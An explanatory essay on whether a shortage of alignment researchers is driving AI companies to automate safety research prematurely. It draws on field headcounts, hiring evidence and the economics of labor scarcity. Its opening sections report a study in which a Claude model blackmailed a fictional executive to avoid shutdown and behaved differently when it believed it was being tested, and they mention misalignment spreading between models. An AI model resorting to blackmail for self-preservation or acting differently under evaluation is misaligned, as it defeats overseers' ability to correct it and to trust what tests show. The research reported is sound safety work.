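# Will a shortage of alignment researchers lead AI companies to automate safety research too early?

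## What alignment research involves and why a shortage might matter

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Alignment researchers look for ways to do this and test whether systems behave as intended. Alignment concerns a system's aims, which are separate from its skill and its morals. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a feature in the magazine Transformer, gives the example of an AI that is aligned with a ruthless scammer and helps run a massive phishing attack. An aligned system may also lack the skill to do what its user wants.

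Most alignment research today concerns large language models. These programs first learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining, and companies then train them further to work as assistants. Many now act as agents that read files, send emails and run programs for a user with little supervision, so a fault in their aims can do damage beyond what a bad answer in a chat could do.

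AI agents have also begun to do alignment research. A possible explanation is that too few people can do it. Some people worry that companies will rely on these agents before they can tell the agents' good work from their bad work. Judging either claim requires some idea of what alignment researchers do.

### One project from start to finish

A recent project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved most of the work that alignment researchers do: choosing a question, designing the experiment, writing code, building data and tests, running the tests, interpreting the result, and combining that result with other evidence to decide whether to release a model.

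While training its Claude 4 models, Anthropic checked them for misaligned behavior and found several faults, the strangest of which was blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, describes the blackmail scenario. The model plays "Alex", an agent with access to a fictional company's email and instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has different goals. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers ruled out honest ways to prevent the shutdown by writing that colleagues had failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive was unreachable. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

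In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked why the model made these threats and what kind of training would prevent them in situations nobody had thought to test.

The researchers began with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to teach good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat, it might not have prepared the model to work alone with an email account, and the model might have fallen back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved machines.

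To design the experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had to find observations that would differ under each explanation. If the later stages of training caused the fault, more of that training should undo any repair. If the fault came from a gap in training, better data should fill it and the benefit should last. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data.

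The researchers then had to write code to run the experiment. In the first demonstration, the model operated a simulated desktop through screenshots and a virtual mouse. This was too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments, so Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as plain text. A program feeds the emails to the model, stores the reply and repeats. To count the cases of blackmail, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sort the transcripts, and they added fixed rules that search for particular strings of text.

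Building the data took many attempts. The first dataset imitated the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and the researchers kept examples in which the AI declined. In a later dataset, a human user faces the dilemma instead and asks Claude for advice. The researchers split up Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. For each part, they had Claude write a user's request, improve it, draft a reply, and rewrite the reply with that part in view.

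They also needed tests that did not resemble the training data. Three of these tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime when tempted. Another was a broad automated audit. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, explains that in such audits one AI agent tries to get the model to misbehave and a separate model judges the transcript. He calls this the best measure available, but very imperfect.

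Surprisingly, about ten thousand examples of an AI declining to misbehave barely helped: the average rate of misbehavior across the three scenarios fell only from 22 percent to 15. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3 percent. The advice dataset did as well as a set of imitation scenarios 28 times its size, although the AI in it never faces a dilemma itself. Most of the advice dataset's benefit came from the final step in making it, a rewrite of the replies. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

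Kutasov and colleagues concluded from these numbers that the gap in safety training was largely to blame, since the gains from better data survived further training and even grew. They also found that training on imitations of the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehavior in the broader audit. A company that stopped there would have lost a warning sign without fixing most of the problem.

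Even a low score on a fair test is ambiguous, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated it was in an evaluation. This finding also needs interpreting, because nobody can be sure that such statements reflect what drives the model's behavior.

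The last task is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic has used the new methods on every Claude model it has put into production since Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score applies to the current set of tests and does not guarantee the same result in other situations. Someone therefore has to weigh it alongside the audits, measurements of the network's internal workings, the impressions of staff who have used the model, and any other evidence.

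Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, call the result of this weighing an overall safety assessment (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). It is a judgment, based on all the evidence, of how likely a model is to be dangerously misaligned. They give an example of how an assessment can fail even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that the next model is safe. Together they would make a strong case if they were independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may be worth little more than one paper.

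### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

These tasks differ in how easy it is to tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues, building on work by Leike, provide terms to describe this difference.

A *crisp task* is one whose success people can verify and experts agree on. For example, writing the program that runs the blackmail scenario a hundred times is crisp, because a second programmer can check whether it runs the scenario as specified.

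A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria for success. Replying thoughtfully to a user in an ethical dilemma is fuzzy because there is no rule for identifying good replies, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. A careful reader can still usually tell a good reply from a bad one, much as people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define what one looks like.

A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a score of zero on the blackmail tests implies about situations nobody has tested. Averaging the answers of more experts would reduce scattered mistakes, but it does not help when the experts all err in the same direction.

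Other sciences also have tasks that are hard to supervise, but they mostly manage because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and then a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process. The decisive test would be whether a powerful model does harm once people are using it, and a company cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as a scenario about a fictional executive's affair, and judge how much these reveal about real use.

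Real work also mixes the categories. A programmer writing a test makes dozens of small choices about what to look for and how to present it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The code could run perfectly, but the file name would reveal the test to the model being examined, and the result might be worthless.

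### The argument from scarcity

Some people automating alignment research say they are doing it because there are too few researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgment more. Their remedy is an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human direction.

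The worry about premature automation starts from the same shortage and arrives somewhere less comfortable. It has four premises.

1. Alignment researchers are scarce.
2. Scarcity of workers brings in machines.
3. This is what is happening at AI companies.
4. The machines arrive before people can trust their work.

If all four hold, the shortage is pushing AI companies to automate alignment research too early. But each can fail separately, and the consequences depend on which one does.

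A shortage here means that there are too few workers of a given kind to do the work employers want done at the going wage. Supply may fall or demand may rise, so a field can grow every year and still be short of people. It may also be short of one kind of researcher and have plenty of another. Making up for a shortage of programmers would require different AI systems than making up for a shortage of people who can weigh evidence about a whole model.

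The second premise is a general claim about economies, and it is not obviously true. Employers who cannot find workers may raise pay, train beginners, or leave the work undone. The third premise is a claim about causes. AI companies might hand research to agents because agents are cheap and fast, even if the companies had plenty of qualified applicants. In that case, training more alignment researchers would do little to slow automation.

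The fourth premise could be true even if the other three were false, and most of the danger comes from it. It also needs a clear standard for "trust". The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no agreed test for whether an AI system is ready to do alignment research on its own. A workable definition is that automation is premature when a company hands a task to AI systems even though the expected harm from their uncaught errors outweighs the gain over the best available alternative.

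Refusing to automate safety research could also be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, on the view Joe Carlsmith presents in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He describes human researchers as "slow, and scarce". If AI speeds up the building of more powerful systems while the work of making them safe still depends on people, he thinks humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back.

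Whether the fourth premise holds also depends on the order in which companies automate tasks, since they hand over one or a few at a time and some are much easier to check than others. Checking means finding out, by human or automated work, whether a result is correct and has been interpreted correctly. If agents write the code for the blackmail test while people still read the transcripts and interpret the scores, those people have a fair chance of noticing a bug. If agents also interpret the scores and draft the overall safety assessment, a mistake could affect the release decision without anyone able to spot it having reviewed the work.

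There is some reason to expect companies to automate alignment research in a favorable order, starting with the work that is easiest to check. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task draws on. Easy verification makes a task easier to automate, because developers can train a model on a reliable signal of success, and it also makes the model's errors easier to catch. If Africa is right, the judgments that are hard to supervise will tend to stay with people longest.

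Researchers disagree about how much protection that gives. Leike expects researchers to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment is their own field. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, so even if a company automates only the easy tasks, its few experienced researchers may have more results to check and less time for each.

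## Which alignment researchers are scarce

When people call alignment researchers scarce, they may mean that the field is small, that jobs stay open for a long time, that pay is high, or that the world needs far more of this work than anyone is doing. Any of these can be true without the others. A field of a few hundred people has no shortage if employers want only a few hundred. Pay can be high because the same people could earn as much elsewhere. And the need for more alignment research creates no vacancies until somebody decides to pay for the work.

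### How many there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, lists 67 active organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimates that they have the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, about twice its estimate for 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21 percent a year. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, but at that rate the total would now be about 730. These figures cover somewhat more than alignment research, because technical AI safety also includes work such as protecting models against attackers.

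The author estimated these numbers by looking at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and then making "an intuitive guess". The biggest teams include those of the AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). OpenAI has 15. Readers thought the company figures looked low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. The author agreed that they might be, since the count covers only full-time safety teams and many other employees may do some safety work. It also leaves out most university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety organization.

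One reader noticed that the author's figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 the author thought fewer than 50 people had done this work in 2016, but the new data put the number above 100. If the author keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, others are probably still missing. The reader suggested that the true total for 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the author's figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

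Some of the revision comes from how the new model counts staff. It assigns each organization its present staff in every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. The author's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 26 percent a year, although part of that rise comes from finding more organizations.

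Another comment compared the field with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, which seems to be growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If that range and the 21 percent figure are both right, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher is rising by 7 to 16 percent a year, even though safety research is growing quickly.

Counts of safety staff at the AI companies differ even more. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

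The two counts of OpenAI's safety staff, 15 and then 200, were made half a year apart. The staff surely did not grow that much in that time, so most of the difference must come from what each count includes. An employee who works on "safety" may be studying deceptive models, writing content rules or catching fraudsters, and Mentat points out that the column's total is not clearly defined.

The companies' own descriptions do not settle which alignment researchers are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, lists OpenAI's subteams and projects, including one on automating alignment, but gives no headcounts for them. It does report ten or more technical staff at the Chinese company Z.ai, but they work on the immediate safety of products, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its rules.

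Nobody knows how many people would be enough. In the discussion under the 2025 field count, one commenter compared the 600 with other technical efforts, using rough figures from ChatGPT: about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, 400,000 people for the Apollo program, and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. Another replied that having too few would be much worse than having too many. Both may be right, but their comments are about how many researchers the world needs, which doesn't determine whether employers have trouble filling their jobs.

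### Beginners are plentiful

Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, short paid programs in which they do a research project under an experienced mentor. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026, notes that these programs attract far more applicants than they can accept. Many accept fewer than 3 percent. Even so, by one estimate from the spring, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish a fellowship in 2026.

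That is a large number for such a small field. If the field had 604 people in 2025 and grew by 21 percent, it added about 127 jobs in a year. Even if it was twice that size and grew by 40 percent, it added fewer than 500. Departures also create some openings, and some fellows do a second fellowship or return to a university, but there are still several finishing fellows for every new job.

The fellowship run by MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the best known, and places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied to the summer 2026 program and 126, or 5.7 percent, received offers. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and 804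 went on to apply to particular mentors.

MATS made that second cut to leave a pool small enough for mentors to review, so some of the 1,187 people it dropped may well have been good enough. It is harder to tell why mentors then ranked only 189 of the 804 as people they might take. The others may have been too weak, or mentors with room for one or two fellows may have seen no point in ranking ten. Some fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that many applicants do fall short.

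Pay for fellows also suggests that beginners are not scarce. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. A fellowship is training, so its stipend is not quite a wage, but programs short of beginners would still have to raise their offers. Thousands already apply on these terms.

With good supervision, beginners can do important work. Fellows in Anthropic's own fellowship program helped find that models from several companies would resort to blackmail. Other fellows studied "subliminal learning". They trained a model on sequences of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for owls. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when both models started from the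 same base model. If enough beginners could do work like this but nobody has time to supervise them, their oversupply is a waste.

### Supervisors are hard to find

MATS Research, the nonprofit behind the fellowship, asked employers what kinds of people they lacked. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and other organizations. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. The interviewees told him that many talented junior people were arriving, but that organizations could not absorb them because too few senior people could supervise and mentor them.

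A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality suffers, and a team that grows too fast overwhelms the people already there. More money does not quickly remove these limits. Organizations therefore look for people who need hardly any guidance, can set a research agenda and can contribute right away, which beginners have had little chance to show they can do.

Such people are also hard to recognize. Academic references help little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong recommendation from a researcher they trust. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Because a bad hire would take up so much of a senior colleague's time, employers would rather turn down a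 good candidate than risk hiring a bad one.

MATS Research calls *research taste* perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. It is the ability to pick promising questions, scope a project sensibly and decide what to do first without constant guidance. In Anthropic's blackmail project, a capable beginner could have written the code, but somebody had to decide which explanations to test and how. If that person had chosen badly, the team could have learned nothing from the experiment, however well the others did their work.

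These interviews are useful but fairly soft evidence. Teichman reported his impressions and did not count answers, and MATS chose the organizations. MATS also trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of the same report, so it may benefit if readers believe researchers are scarce. Employers in most fields complain that good people are hard to find, even when they have not tried paying more. However, MATS has no obvious reason to invent a glut of newcomers, since it trains them.

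Google DeepMind's safety team also reports a shortage of people, but it does not insist on experienced researchers. In a 2025 hiring notice, Google DeepMind called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck", and a year later the team was recruiting again for several roles. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes a process that usually takes at least a couple of months and in which only a very small number of candidates reach the last interviews. Some of the roles depend more on engineering, so at least one large employer still has room for strong engineers who are new to alignment.

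### AI tools raise the demand for judgment

Not long ago, companies mainly lacked people to run experiments. In early 2024, an earlier team at MATS (yams, Jones and colleagues) interviewed 31 people in the field and sorted researchers into types. *Iterators* are skilled at running many experiments quickly and learning from each. *Connectors* are conceptual thinkers who open up new lines of research. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

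Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators above all. They had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Hardly any organization was looking for Connectors. In small organizations, the founder was usually a Connector and hired others to test the founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that the field was full of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

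In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organizations MATS Research interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, because AI would be doing more of the day-to-day experimental work. Over the next two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people with the research taste and strategic judgment to direct AI systems. MATS spoke to different people in its two rounds of interviews, so some of the change may come from the sample. It also hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, which is a reason to be careful with the new forecasts.

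The interviewees' observations are stronger evidence than their predictions. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving toward agents that build whole program features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, which could leave tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite.

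Google DeepMind has changed its interviews accordingly. Farquhar and Shah mostly care how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents, and they expect most people who decline to use one to fail the engineering interviews. Some beginners are very good with agents, so this does not exclude them. Writing code quickly now matters less, and knowing what to ask for and spotting a bad answer matter more.

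The same seems to be happening in AI research generally. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes companies racing to automate research while placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct it. If this holds for alignment, AI agents could clear much of the backlog that worried employers in 2024 and increase their need for good judges of research.

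### How much of the shortage is a choice

Some of the apparent shortage of alignment researchers plainly results from organizations' own hiring decisions. MATS Research found that a few larger, well-established organizations had the capacity to take on more people but could not because of internal headcount limits. Such an organization has no shortage of researchers, but has decided, perhaps without much thought, to use its positions for something else.

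The leading AI companies also don't have general trouble recruiting. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but it still hired more people than it lost. These figures cover all kinds of AI research. If only a few percent of a company's staff work on safety while its research teams grow this fast, its priorities must be part of the reason.

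New posts would not help much, though, if a company could fill them only with beginners whom nobody had time to supervise. The company might have to pay more to hire senior people. Higher pay can work well for one company but do little for the field, because in the short run many of the people it attracts will be leaving another organization's safety team. In June 2026, Axios reported, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper is not known for alignment work, but a senior alignment researcher who made the same move would also leave a gap at DeepMind.

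High pay could also attract experienced people from capabilities research, because the skills overlap a good deal. Anthropic's advertisement for an alignment research engineer describes someone who is both a scientist and an engineer and wants to build and run machine learning experiments, which is roughly what a capabilities team would want too. The employer therefore has to match what the same person could earn by making models more powerful, so a high salary for an alignment researcher is weak evidence of a shortage of alignment researchers in particular.

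How soon such a recruit becomes useful depends on the job. According to yams and colleagues, an Iterator from outside the field may need six months or more of extra study. They thought hiring a Connector from outside was nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by doing it a lot, preferably in conversation with others who have. MATS Research found that AI companies already rely heavily on their own engineers, who know the systems, to build safety methods into finished products. A company that wanted more people for that work, or more Iterators, could therefore probably get many of them within a year by moving its own staff, but it could not get many good Connectors that way.

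For those, the only lasting remedy is training, and employers have a reason to do too little of it. They give up some of the mentor's working time, and the trainee may later leave for a competitor. Farquhar and Shah encourage their team to advise outside researchers and are pleased that many of its alumni now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. They regard this as an investment in the whole field, though a less public-spirited manager might see it as training other companies' staff for free.

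The first premise of the argument from scarcity is therefore true of senior researchers but not of beginners. No employer can train a senior researcher quickly, so a company that needs one this year faces a real shortage, whoever caused it. Over five years, the shortage depends much more on how many beginners employers hire and train. If companies respond to coding agents by hiring fewer juniors, as the people MATS interviewed expect, fewer researchers will get the supervised practice they need to develop senior-level judgment, and the shortage will last longer.

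## When a shortage of workers favors machines: the economic theory

An employer short of skilled workers may turn to machines. Economists have argued for almost a century about when scarce labor has this effect. Much depends on whether the machine takes over work that people would otherwise do or makes each person's work more valuable.

### Expensive labor as a spur to invention

The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs is "itself a spur to invention". He expected inventors to economize on whichever input had become more expensive. If wages rose faster than the price of machinery, inventors would look for ways to do the same work with fewer people.

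The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk made a similar argument in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), whose central point Pomfret (1974) summarizes in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*. Because land was plentiful in America, people gave up more to work for wages than they did in England, and employers had to pay them more. American manufacturers therefore had a stronger reason to buy machines, and Habakkuk believed this led to faster technological progress in the United States than in Britain.

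The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* that firms want to cut their total cost and do not care which input the saving comes from. A manufacturer whose wage bill has risen by $100 gains as much from saving $100 on coal as from saving $100 on wages. Salter also pointed out that a competitive firm buys more of each input until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs. At that point no input is expensive relative to what it contributes, so the firm has no particular reason to save on one rather than another.

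Salter was right about motives, but a firm that cares only about total cost may still have reason to concentrate on saving labor. Suppose it spends 80 on labor and 20 on coal, and its engineers could cut the use of either by 10 percent with equal effort. The labor improvement would save 8 and the coal improvement 2. If wages double and the firm keeps the same workers, the labor improvement would save 16 and the coal improvement still 2. But if the engineers could just as easily cut coal use by 90 percent, that would save 18, more than the 16 from labor, so they should work on coal even after wages double. Hicks's claim therefore depends on how easy each kind of improvement is to find.

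### When scarcity works against new technology

Scarce labor can also discourage invention. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarcity can reduce the return on a new technology, both by leaving fewer workers to use it and by making firms less profitable.

Suppose a firm has ten tasks, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Each worker can do one task, and the firm assigns the most valuable tasks first. With eight workers, the firm leaves the tasks worth 2 and 1 undone, so a machine that can do any one task adds 2. With only four workers, the most valuable task left undone is worth 6, so the same machine adds 6. A machine that costs 4 is therefore worth buying only when the firm is short of workers.

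Now suppose the firm is considering a tool that makes every worker's output 10 percent more valuable. Four workers do tasks worth 34 in total, so the tool would add 3.4. Eight do tasks worth 52, so it would add 5.2. If the tool costs 4, the firm should buy it when it has eight workers but not when it has four.

The machine and the tool have opposite effects on the value of hiring one more person. A firm with four workers would gain 6 from a fifth. With the machine, it would gain only 5, because the machine already does the task worth 6. With the tool, it would gain 6.6. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the *marginal product of labor*. A technology is *labor-saving* if improving it lowers the marginal product of labor, and *labor-complementary* if improving it raises the marginal product.

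Acemoglu proved that this distinction determines the effect of scarcity under fairly general conditions. Write a firm's output as G(L, Z, θ), where L is the amount of labor, Z stands for all other inputs, such as land and equipment, and θ (theta) is the level of technology. Developing technology of level θ costs C(θ). An inventor who sells the technology to firms chooses θ to make G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ) as large as possible. At the best choice, a slight further improvement would add exactly as much to output as to cost:

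∂G/∂θ = dC/dθ

The left side is the extra output from a small improvement in technology, with labor and other inputs held fixed. The right side is the extra cost of that improvement. Write θ* for the level of technology that satisfies this equation. Differentiating the equation with respect to L gives the change in θ* when the amount of labor changes slightly:

dθ*/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) / (d²C/dθ² − ∂²G/∂θ²)

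Acemoglu assumes that each improvement in technology costs more than the previous one and adds no more output than the previous one did. The denominator is then positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. The numerator is a cross-derivative, which measures how much the marginal product of labor changes when technology improves slightly.

- If ∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0, the technology is labor-saving, and scarcer labor leads to more advanced technology.
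- If ∂²G/∂L∂θ > 0, the technology is labor-complementary, and scarcer labor leads to less advanced technology.

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the same number also measures how much the benefit of better technology changes when the firm adds workers. If better technology makes an extra worker less useful, then better technology is more useful to the firm when it has fewer workers.

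In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, θ measures how far technology has shifted tasks from workers to capital. With the other inputs set to 1 and labor written as L, output is 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)] and the cost of technology is 3θ²/2. The cross-derivative of output with respect to L and θ is −L^(−2/3), which is negative, so a fall in L encourages technology. The best level of technology is θ* = 1 − L^(1/3). If L is 1/64, the wage is 4 and θ* is 0.75. If the government then sets a minimum wage of 5, employment falls to 1/125 and θ* rises to 0.80, just as it would if the supply of workers had fallen to that level. Employment falls by almost half but θ* rises by only 0.05, so the response can be small even when it goes in the direction Hicks and Habakkuk predicted.

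Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology complements labor. In the common Cobb–Douglas formula, for example, better technology multiplies whatever workers and equipment produce, so it always makes an extra worker more valuable. Economists who use this formula will find that a shortage of workers slows progress, but only because that result is built into the formula. In models where machines take over particular tasks, a shortage tends to speed progress up.

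A technology that makes workers more productive can also be labor-saving if something else limits output. A sharper scythe lets each harvester cut more wheat, so an additional harvester adds more to the harvest as long as some wheat would otherwise go uncut. But if the harvesters already on the farm can now cut the whole field, an additional one adds nothing to the harvest.

In Acemoglu's model, wages can rise over the decades even though each new machine, taken alone, reduces the need for workers. Each new round of machines lowers the marginal product of labor at first, but it also adds to the knowledge that later firms build on. Acemoglu offers this model in reply to the objection that technology must be mostly labor-complementary because wages have risen along with it for a very long time.

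The theorem also applies separately to each kind of labor. Acemoglu suggests that machines in the early industrial revolution may have replaced skilled artisans, while more recent technology has made college graduates more productive. A shortage of senior researchers would therefore encourage technology that does their work and discourage technology that replaces juniors but needs a senior to direct it. Acemoglu thinks the effect of scarcity in practice is an open question and probably varies by industry and period, so evidence has to come from particular cases in which workers became scarce.

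### Adopting a machine and inventing one

Inventing a machine and adopting one are separate decisions, and different people usually make them. An inventor pays for development once and needs enough buyers to recover the cost. An employer who adopts an existing machine pays only its price. When a small occupation is short of workers, its employers may therefore be too few to pay for an invention, but the shortage may still lead them to adopt a machine developed for a much larger market.

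Adopting more machines is also not necessarily progress. Suppose scarce labor led American firms to buy machines that British firms had declined. Acemoglu points out that, if markets were fully competitive, the same machines would have reduced British output after subtracting their cost, since otherwise British firms would have bought them too. More invention is more likely to be a gain. Inventors usually capture only part of the benefit of a new technology, so they invent too little. A shortage that prompts them to invent more can therefore raise output even after subtracting the cost of development.

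The rule for adopting an existing machine follows from comparing two ways to do a fixed amount of work. Suppose the job takes H days by hand and the daily wage is w, so doing it by hand costs w × H. A machine costs m and saves h days, so doing the job with the machine costs m + w × (H − h). The machine is cheaper when

w × h > m

The employer should adopt the machine when the daily wage times the days of work saved exceeds the machine's cost. That cost includes interest, repairs, the pay of anyone needed to run the machine, and any expensive mistakes it makes, all counted over the same period as the savings.

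Suppose a machine costs 60 and saves 40 days of work. At a daily wage of 1, it saves 40 in wages, so the employer would lose 20 by buying it. At a daily wage of 2, it saves 80, so the employer would gain 20. The employer breaks even at a daily wage of 1.5, the machine's cost divided by the days it saves.

Many things besides a shortage of workers can lead an employer to adopt a machine. At a wage of 1, the employer would adopt it if its price fell to 30, or if a better model saved 70 days. Cheap labor can make people give up a machine they already have. Acemoglu cites the historian Mark Elvin's suggestion that this happened in China, where people spun hemp with a sophisticated wheel in the fourteenth century but later abandoned it.

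A shortage can also make a machine worthwhile when wages have not risen. An employer who cannot find more people at the going wage should value a worker's day by the other work that could be done in it. Suppose the wage is 1 a day, but each worker could instead do neglected work worth 2 a day. A machine that saves 40 days of work then saves only 40 in wages but frees time for work worth 80. An outsider who looked only at wages would think the employer was wrong to pay more than 40 for it.

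### The reaper

Economic historians have tested the adoption rule on the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) recounts this history. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented one in 1834, but American farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation for the boom was that the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and drove up the price of wheat. In the 1960s, Paul David, an economist at Stanford, argued instead that most farms before the mid-1850s were too small for a reaper to be profitable.

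A farmer cannot buy a third of a reaper. The machine costs the same whether it cuts 10 acres or 100, while the wages it saves grow with the acreage. If it saves d days of work per acre, a farm with S acres of grain saves d × S days, and the farmer breaks even at a threshold of

S* = m / (w × d)

Suppose a machine costs 60 and saves one day of work per acre. At a daily wage of 1, it saves enough to cover its cost only on farms with at least 60 acres of wheat, so a farmer with 40 acres should not buy it. At a daily wage of 2, the threshold falls to 30 acres, and the same farmer should buy it. Higher wages can therefore lead farmers to adopt machines even when their farms have not grown.

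David argued that something like this happened in the Midwest. Farms were growing, and railroad builders were competing for workers, which raised wages relative to the price of reapers. According to Pomfret, David found that the falling threshold mattered more than the growth of farms. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper, gives David's threshold as 46 acres at the start of the 1850s. The threshold exceeded the average wheat acreage by 21 acres in 1849–53 and by 5 acres over the next four years.

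The economist Alan Olmstead replied that farmers shared reapers, so the relevant acreage was the total a machine cut, whoever owned the land. In the example above, two neighbors with 20 acres each fall below the 30-acre threshold at a wage of 2, but together they would save 80 in wages with a machine that costs 60. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 had joint buyers, as did 23 percent in 1859. Other owners cut their neighbors' grain for a fee. An 1849 advertisement claimed that many buyers had earned back the price in a year this way. That may be an exaggeration, but farmers' diaries also mention sharing. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, used much more data and found that a surprising number of early buyers had small farms.

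Many farms could share one threshing machine, which separates grain from straw. A typical machine cost $500 to $1,000 and needed nine men to run it. Few farmers could justify that expense and labor for their own crop alone, so crews took the machines from farm to farm and charged about five cents a bushel.

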